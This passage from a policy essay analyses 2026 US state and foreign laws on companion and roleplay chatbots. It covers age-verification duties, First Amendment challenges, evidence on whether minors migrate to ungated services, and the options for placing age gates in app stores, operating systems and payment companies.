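The service would therefore have to check ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that in an app this will largely mean using an age signal from the operating system or app store. On a website, the company must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, a standard from the state's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations under that law accept face scans, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

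Once the service has checked ages, it has a strong incentive to exclude minors. If it excludes them, it must publish a description of its age check and keep the description up to date, but it avoids nearly all the other new duties. If it admits minors, it must assess the risks to them before releasing or substantially modifying a chatbot, document what it did about those risks, write a crisis protocol and build parental controls. It may also need an independent audit every two years, starting by 2029.

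The risk assessment is a good idea because model updates can weaken a teen version's safeguards. The audit would check whether companies meet these requirements, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most dedicated roleplay companies.

The duty to check ages begins on 1 January 2027, but most of the protections don't apply until July. Public prosecutors can then seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can also sue over many violations.

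### New York's 12 features

New York's law, signed on 28 October, takes effect in full on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, including general assistants. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars companies from providing any of 12 features unless they have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor.

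Some of the features are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide, encouraging secrecy or producing sexually explicit material. Others are normal for a companion chatbot. The chatbot may not suggest that it is a human character, real or fictional, or that it has human emotions. It may not imply a personal relationship, offer its own opinions, flatter the user, or ask about feelings beyond what a direct answer requires. It also may not use personal information the user gave it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.

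A teen version of the roleplay service would be almost impossible under these rules. The pirate captain from the earlier example is a fictional human, so the service would probably break the law if he introduced himself to a 15-year-old. A narrator telling an interactive story about the captain might be legal, since a narrator needn't claim to be anyone. But to keep its existing characters, the service would realistically have to exclude minors.

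Until detailed regulations are in force, the company must reasonably guard against circumvention of its age check and keep as little data as is reasonable. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the data immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep them. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

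The Business Council of New York State's memo on an earlier version of the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objected that the bill set two conflicting standards. The bill defined a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, yet in practice it made companies check everyone's age. Both provisions are still in the final text, but they can work together. The company has to check everyone's age, and the knowledge standard protects it when a minor gets past a reasonable check.

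That protection could be broad, because the interim standard sets no maximum false adult rate. If a service has 10,000 minors and its check passes 2% of them as adults, the company could give those 200 minors explicit roleplay without necessarily breaking this law.

The case is harder when one of the 200 writes "I'm 13". ChatGPT adjusted its answers when testers did this, but left the testers in the adult version. A court may have to decide whether a company "knows" a user's age when its software has evidently used it. It is safest for the company to assume that it does, because the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation and the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by message, conversation or child. If each message counted, 40 bad replies to one child could cost $1 million. Only the state attorney general can bring these cases.

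Whether the law applies depends on where the user physically is, so a VPN doesn't change it. If a company skips the check for a Brooklyn teenager who appears to be in Ohio, it is still providing the features to someone in New York.

### What Connecticut asks about the chatbot

Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. Most of the other laws instead require companies to take reasonable measures. Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut's list of harmful interactions as broader than those in the other states. The list includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

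The invented service would have to exclude minors in Connecticut too, since its model is meant to produce explicit and violent scenes. A filter that failed once in 1,000 conversations might count as a reasonable measure elsewhere, but in Connecticut the known failure rate could be evidence that harm was foreseeable. Read strictly, the law would rule out almost every chatbot for teenagers, because any large language model can be made to fail if somebody tries hard enough. It could also penalize companies that publish their failures, as OpenAI does, because publishing them makes them easier to foresee. The law's effect depends largely on how courts interpret "reasonably".

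### What the laws do for adults

All 12 states that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. These duties cover adults. Oregon goes further than most by requiring the company to intervene again, in a way based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, and Colorado restricts chatbots' claims to be a doctor, dietitian or lawyer.

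California's new law keeps the crisis protocol for users of every age. Under the state's earlier law, users harmed by violations can seek at least $1,000 for each one, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. New York's earlier law, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals and regular reminders that the companion is not human, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

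These rules help adults who are in crisis or confused about what they are talking to. They do very little for an adult who knows her companion is software but can't stop talking to it. In New York, all 12 restrictions, including the one on encouraging people to isolate themselves, stop applying once the company determines that a user is an adult. California gives companies the option of protecting everyone, which would help adults who are dependent on a chatbot, but permissive roleplay companies are the least able to choose it.

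### Australia, Britain and Congress

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes, which its eSafety regulator registered in September 2025 and which have applied since March 2026. Companion services that can produce sexually explicit or self-harm material must keep it from children, and asking users for their birthday isn't enough. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. The trigger resembles Connecticut's because both depend on what the chatbot can produce, but an Australian service can keep its permissive version if it checks ages properly.

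Britain's Online Safety Act predates most companion apps and covers them unevenly. A platform where users publish characters for other people falls under the Act's rules on user-generated content. A chatbot that can generate pornographic images falls under the pornography rules. Neither set of rules may apply to a one-to-one companion that writes only text, doesn't search the web and has no sharing features. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This extension would help with child abuse material, but it wouldn't by itself require an age check for erotic text, which is legal.

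Members of the US Congress have proposed three quite different approaches:

- The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify every user's age.
- The CHATBOT Act, from April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and switch off rewards and notifications. Ambrose calls it flawed but right to emphasise parents.
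- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. It doesn't depend on age, so it could do the most for adults.

In late October 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

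### What the Supreme Court allowed

Any American law that makes adults prove their age before reading something must satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts apply one of three tests. If a law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, almost any rational justification is enough. If it targets protected speech because of its content, it faces strict scrutiny, and the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. If a law burdens protected speech only incidentally, it faces intermediate scrutiny and must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

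In US Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six of the nine justices rejected a challenge by pornography companies to Texas's age-check law. The Court's reasoning went like this:

1. States may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, though they may not keep it from adults.
2. The power to do that includes the ordinary means of doing it, such as asking for proof of age.
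3. Adults therefore have a right to see the material, but no right to see it without an age check.
4. The burden on adults is incidental, so intermediate scrutiny applies, and the Texas law passes.

The companies argued that other measures would work better and that children would find the same material elsewhere. The Court replied that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive method or a law that covers every source. Courts may therefore uphold an age-check law for roleplay services even if children switching to other services is a serious problem in practice.

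A law aimed at explicit roleplay would probably survive a constitutional challenge after *Paxton*. The Texas law's definition covers material that "describes" sex acts as well as material that shows them, so text might qualify. A court would still have to decide how to apply the law's threshold, a third of a site's material, to a chatbot that writes something different for each user.

### Why companionship and flattery are different

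The first step of the argument fails for most of the items on New York's list. States have long had the power to keep pornography from minors, but no comparable traditional power to keep compliments from them. If minors have a right to hear a chatbot say "That's a clever idea", requiring adults to show ID before they can hear it burdens speech that is lawful for adults and minors alike, and a court could well apply strict scrutiny.

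Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. Hutnik and Pruden (2025), in *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards*, also think it probably applies only to obscene content, though they think its reasoning raises wider questions. Free speech groups are more worried. In *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, FIRE criticises the Court for inventing a category of "partially protected speech".

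No court appears to have ruled on any of the new companion chatbot laws, so the best guide is a set of conflicting rulings on social media and apps. Several went against the states:

- In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can cause harm (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). This is the closest parallel to New York's list.
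- In February 2026 another judge stopped Virginia from enforcing age checks and a one-hour daily limit for under-16s. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reported that exemptions for news, sport and gaming sites made the law content-based. New York defines its banned features largely by what the chatbot says, so it seems at least as exposed.
- In June a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but let stand a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).
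- A preliminary ruling on Texas's app store law, reproduced by FindLaw, compared it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door.

Other courts have sided with the states. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis attribute the decision to moral panic. In August a judge refused to block California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a personalised feed is less like speech than like a "mirror" of the user's interests. California could try the same argument for a companion that adapts to its user, but a chatbot's sentences look much more like speech than the order of posts in a feed does.

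Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is legally speech. In the Setzer family's case against Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds (Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025)). She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The settlement ended the case before a higher court could consider either point. Adults facing an age check would probably rely on that right, so her ruling helps the states less than the headlines suggested.

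xAI has had less success in defending an image tool. A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, citing the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualised images (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). That ban protects the people in the pictures whatever the user's age, so it says little about how a court would treat a flirtatious chatbot.

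### Are these good laws?

Supporters argue that voluntary measures have failed and that children have died. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state assembly, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media told Levy that the result was "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country".

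The new laws also address the right problem, because both California and New York regulate how a chatbot builds attachment as well as its sexual content. They also cover many general assistants, and coverage that broad is hard to get into law. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

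In an August 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose argued that legislators were copying failed social media policies. Ambrose advised against age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy, and warned that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is costly to follow and protects few children. But Ambrose supported parental controls, standards for AI that offers professional services, and rules for conversations about suicide, and so accepted a fair amount of what the states have done.

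The criticism of time limits has some support, since South Korea's gaming curfew barely changed how long teenagers slept. But California combines its limits with restrictions on memory, notifications and romantic behaviour, and nobody has tested that combination. The differences between state laws are a burden, though the invented service could avoid most of it by checking everyone's age and excluding minors in every state. The burden is greater for companies that want to build something decent for teenagers, because they have to satisfy all the rules at once.

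Startups face a similar difficulty. An industry group, the American Innovators Network, told California legislators that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to California State Assembly's *SB 1119*. The audit exemption addresses part of that complaint. The Business Council of New York State warned that if companies withdrew or restricted their products, poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would lose most. Remembering past lessons certainly makes an AI tutor better. New York's memory rule should still allow a tutor to remember that a pupil struggles with fractions, because the rule covers only health and personal matters.

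Vagueness is the most serious flaw in New York's law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company may make its chatbot cold to everyone whose age it hasn't checked, including adults. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. Restoring that condition would let a chatbot praise a good essay but not a starvation diet.

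## Would users move to chatbots that have no age gate?

A roleplay company that shuts out minors to comply with these laws cannot control where they go next. Nobody appears to have published how many switch to a service with no age gate. The best evidence comes from interviews with people who run such services, and from how easy it is to build one.

### Sites anyone can build

Someone can start a roleplay site without training a model. They can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to copy, or pay a hosting company to run it. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four people who had launched such platforms. One of them, Noé Campo, built Seewa AI by himself in three weeks. It had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month. Another, Minh Luong, ran OpenCharacter alone until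 he sold it, and says it now has 100,000 users. Users could connect models of their choice, including open-weight ones with the safety guardrails removed, which Luong said would "pretty much say anything".

Running a site like this is cheap. Suppose a user sends 100 messages a day, and for each one the model reads 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier conversation and writes 200. At illustrative prices of 20 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, this user would cost the site about 9 cents a day, or $2.80 a month. Seewa's cheaper subscription is $12.49 a month.

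People can also run a model on their own computer, where no company can impose an age gate. The main obstacle is memory. People often compress a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to 4 bits, or half a byte, each. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, one with 24 billion needs 12, and one with 70 billion needs 35, plus some room for the conversation. A good gaming computer can handle the first two, but the third is too big for almost any consumer graphics card. A teenager with a school laptop would have to use a small model, which would probably lose track of the story sooner.

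### How many of these services check ages?

Ofcom's work covers a representative sample of pornography sites, but no published audit appears to do the same for companion sites. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay platforms and found that many did not ask for verifiable proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. It did not say what percentage this was. Some of these platforms offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm.

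*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared the published policies of six romantic AI platforms and found that the Chinese platforms use real-name verification to identify minors. One of them, Maoxiang, puts verified minors in a restricted mode that they can't leave until they turn 18. Replika and Nomi only state that they are for adults and may delete under-age accounts, while Grok accepts users from 13. The paper didn't test how these policies are applied, so a company could be running checks that it doesn't mention or failing to run those it does. But the policies suggest that English-language services lack checks by choice. The Chinese approach has an obvious drawback, since it connects a person's legal name to an account full of intimate conversations.

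### Where did Character.AI's teenagers go?

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 was a good opportunity to measure how many users move to other chatbots, but no traffic or survey data seem to show where the teenagers went. According to Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, the analytics company Similarweb doesn't separate out under-18s, so its data wouldn't show whether a rise in visits to another site came from minors.

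The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The Bureau found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and developers eager to supply them. Dennis Colley, who launched a platform called HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Luong gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and said they came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". The Bureau doesn't say when this happened, so some of them may have been adults fed up with Character.AI's filter.

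These developers show that some users moved, but their sites are small. OpenCharacter's 100,000 users equal 0.5% of Character.AI's 20 million, and Seewa has only 400. A larger service could take in many more. Novi, the company behind the companion site Joi.com, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Together, the 110 platforms covered by *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) received between 46 and 91 million visits a month from people in the UK, though that total includes a share of Snapchat's traffic because Snapchat has a built-in companion.

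Many teenagers may have moved to more mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes a survey of British teenagers in which ChatGPT was by far the most common tool used as a companion, at 78%, and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason for using a companion. A teenager who switched from Character.AI to ChatGPT would have moved to a service that refuses explicit roleplay, a much better outcome than moving to Joi.com. Others may have stayed on Character.AI with a false age or stopped altogether.

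### Is it easier to switch chatbots than pornography sites?

One reason to expect many users to move is that a rival roleplay site is easy to supply. A pornography site needs a stock of videos, whereas a roleplay site needs a model, which it can copy, and characters, which users write for free. Many popular characters come from existing fiction, so a rival can quickly offer its own versions of them. Communities can move too, because much of the conversation about Character.AI happens outside it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that young people share their characters and funny conversations on TikTok. A link to another site can reach the same audience there.

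On the other hand, people get attached to a particular character. Someone who leaves a companion loses its memory of them, while a viewer who can't open one pornography site loses very little by using another. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes a teenager who wrote of losing access, "I cried over it for days." According to Sherwood News, Character.AI gave some of its heaviest young users a few extra weeks of hour-long chats with their existing characters. This suggests the company also thought those characters would be hard to replace.

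Attachment could either discourage or encourage switching, though. Grief might lead one teenager to give up on chatbots and another to spend a weekend rebuilding a lost chatbot boyfriend on a site with no rules. The second teenager is more likely to have already been dependent. Attachment should therefore reduce the number of people who switch, but those who do may be the ones the age gate was most meant to protect.

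A gate's overall benefit depends partly on how many minors move to ungated services and how harmful those services are. Suppose a gate keeps out a group of minors, a share *d* of them move to an ungated service, and that service does *k* times as much harm to each of them as the old one did. If all of them were equally at risk before, the group's total harm falls only when *d* × *k* is less than 1. In the American pornography data, about a fifth of the hours on restricted sites moved to open ones. If a fifth of minors moved from a gated chatbot, the new service would have to be five times as harmful to cancel out the benefit. But if that fifth had suffered half of the original harm, the new service would only have to be twice as harmful.

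It seems quite possible that users of some of these sites would move to chatbots that have no age gate, but nobody has measured how many do. A decent study would recruit teenage users before a ban, record which chatbots they use for several months afterwards, and ask about their sleep, dependence and time spent on chatbots.

### What regulators have done about companion apps

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app didn't check users' ages. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age check Luka had added since the order was still deficient.

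In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi in January 2026, and the case was still open in June. Ofcom is examining whether Joi.com failed to keep children from pornography and whether Novi failed to assess if children were likely to use the service (*Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance*, 2026). Ofcom has finished a case against a different kind of AI service, the "nudification" site Undress.cc, and fined its owner £50,000 for inadequate age checks. The owner made the site unavailable in the UK, so children there would need a VPN to reach it.

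Australia has got further with companion apps, and apparently without fining anyone. The four companion services that eSafety questioned have responded in different ways since receiving its notices in October 2025:

- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat from its version for under-18s.
- Chub AI blocked Australian users.
- Chai stopped offering free chats with its companions and now requires a subscription.
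- Nomi promised to add further age assurance.

eSafety counts these as positive developments, and they are, but only Character.AI has clearly put an age check in front of its chats. Requiring a subscription will stop children who can't pay, but many teenagers have debit cards. Chub AI's departure removes a service with no dedicated safety staff or moderators, though adults in Australia lose it too.

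All of these companies were large enough to attract a regulator's attention. A fine is a much weaker threat to someone who has $100 a month in revenue and could build another site in three weeks. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users are also teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Regulators would not reach those users even by shutting down every company in this section.

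### Where else could a gate sit?

Regulators can't pursue thousands of small sites one at a time, so some legislators want to put the age gate in something all those sites depend on.

| Location | What it reaches | What it misses | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot service | Everyone who uses that service | Every other service | A separate check for each service |
| App store | Apps in the store, including those by tiny developers | Websites | An age check even for people who want only harmless apps |
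| Operating system | Apps on the phone or computer | Websites with no app, and devices set up with a false age | An age band shared with every app |
| Payment company | Services that charge | Free chats | Lawful adult businesses may lose their income |
| Search engine | Sites people find by searching | Links on Reddit, Discord and TikTok | Lawful sites become harder to find |
| Model host | Small sites that rent a model | Copies people have already downloaded | Developers may have to identify themselves |

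**App stores.** Texas requires app stores to verify users' ages, link minors' accounts to a parent's, and get the parent's permission before a minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must also give their apps age ratings (Biometric Update, *App store age verification law back on in Texas*). A parent who has never heard of roleplay apps would at least learn that their child wanted one, but an inaccurate rating could mislead them about what the app contains. The advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io looked up 4,346 AI character and companion apps in the Apple and Google stores and found that 60% were rated as accessible to minors, PPC Land (2026) reported. Some of these are presumably tame, but a parent who sees a permissive one rated "Teen" has little reason to refuse.

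The Texas law is in force while the courts decide whether it is constitutional. The judge who compared it to checking ages at the door of a bookshop applied strict scrutiny and blocked it in late 2025. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling in June 2026. It reasoned in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. On that view the law faces intermediate scrutiny at most, which the judges thought it would probably pass. In July the Supreme Court let the law stay in effect while the lawsuits continue, as Totenberg and Martin (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*.

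If the appeals court's reasoning survives, a state could require a parent's permission to download a companion app that is merely affectionate, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the app containing anything obscene. That requirement would be much harder to justify under the Supreme Court's pornography ruling. But the reasoning applies to the download, so it wouldn't support rules about what the companion says afterwards.

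Utah and Louisiana have also passed app-store laws. Utah's was due to take effect in May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025). Louisiana is in the same federal circuit as Texas, so the June order should carry more weight there than in Utah. In Britain, Ofcom is preparing a report that could lead to duties for app stores, according to RPC's *Ofcom seeks evidence on age-assurance measures* (2026).

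**Operating systems.** California's age-signal law, AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in September 2026 with AB 1856, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). It works like this:

1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user. It doesn't ask for proof.
2. The system converts the answer into one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
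3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request the band, either from the operating system or through the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must go by that information instead.

The signal doesn't block anything by itself, but a developer that receives it knows the user's age range, so other laws, such as Adam's Law, apply to the developer. A roleplay company whose app receives the "13 to 15" band can't claim that it took the user for an adult. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

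A teenager who sets up their own phone can still enter a false birthday, and developers aren't liable for what happens when a child borrows an adult's device. A more serious gap is that the law doesn't cover websites that have no app, and many of the smallest roleplay services could operate that way. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an April 2026 draft would have required browsers to pass the signal to websites that are legally required to check ages, but legislators later removed that requirement. EFF (2026) had warned of "a massive expansion of the privacy and security risks", and dropped its opposition once legislators removed browsers and websites and exempted open-source developers. It still objects to the underlying law.

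EFF's concern is reasonable, because a signal sent to many websites gives each of them another fact about the visitor. But the change that made the law less intrusive also left out the sites that are hardest for a regulator to reach. Ambrose's proposed child flag would cover websites as well as apps, but a site that ignores age-check laws could ignore the flag too. To keep a child off such a site, the browser or device would have to block it.

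The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, suggested the simpler option of letting developers tell the app store not to offer their apps to minors. The committee saw some appeal in this for adult-only apps but rejected it as a general rule, because companies would use it to avoid their duties towards minors and children would lose access to valuable services. Limiting the option to explicit roleplay apps would largely avoid these problems.

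**Payment companies** can cut off a site's income, though Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* (2025) warns that getting a British court to order this may take a long time. Cutting off payments also wouldn't immediately affect most users. Seewa earns roughly $100 a month, which at its listed prices means four to eight subscribers, or 1% to 2% of its users. The rest chat for free, up to ten messages a day. Losing the subscription income might still persuade a developer to give up. Adults could lose lawful services too, because payment companies tend to be cautious and may drop these along with unlawful ones.

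Search engines matter less for finding ungated chatbots than for finding pornography. Campo said that Seewa launched with no search presence, and he promotes it through Discord and a list of more than 40 Reddit pages. If other small sites recruit in the same way, Reddit, Discord and TikTok could do more than Google to keep teenagers away from them by removing adverts for ungated sexual roleplay from places where teenagers gather, which would affect adults very little.

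**Model hosts** include websites that distribute open-weight models and companies that rent out computers to run them. The rental companies could require roleplay sites to check ages, which would reach many tiny sites through a smaller number of suppliers. But they would need to find out what each customer is doing, and a developer could switch to a host abroad that checks its customers less closely. Restricting downloads is less promising, because people can copy a model from anyone who has it, and the same model may also be used for tax advice or tutoring.

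### Would a good gated product draw adults away from worse ones?

There is a case for allowing permissive products behind an age gate even if teenagers can still find ungated sites. Many adults will roleplay with an AI whatever the law permits, and they are better off using a service with security staff and a crisis protocol. The Bureau's interviews show how little privacy users can have elsewhere. Seewa told its users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but Campo could read all of them. Luong also read users' chats and found some of them "quite disturbing". If paying adults left ungated sites for a better service, those sites would have less money to attract minors.

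The gate may weaken this effect, since pornography sites lost visitors when they added checks. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. A gated app also isn't necessarily less manipulative. The Bureau describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found that 37.4% of the chatbots' replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt. An adult who moved from Seewa to one of these apps might get better security but a chatbot that is more manipulative when they try to leave.

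A well-known company could also attract adults who would never have tried a small site. Suppose adults spend 100 hours on a new gated product, of which 30 would otherwise have gone to ungated services and 70 to something harmless. Total harm falls only if an hour on an ungated service is more than about 3.3 times (100 ÷ 30) as harmful as an hour on the gated one.

To find out, researchers would need a gated product that launches in some countries months before others. They could use browsing records like those in the American pornography study to compare time spent on ungated chatbots in the two groups of countries, before and after the launch. If that time clearly fell in the countries that got the product first, and total roleplay rose little, that would be good evidence for the argument. If ungated use stayed level while total use climbed, the gated product would mostly have created new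 demand. OpenAI's delayed adult mode would be a good test if the company released it in stages and shared the dates in advance.
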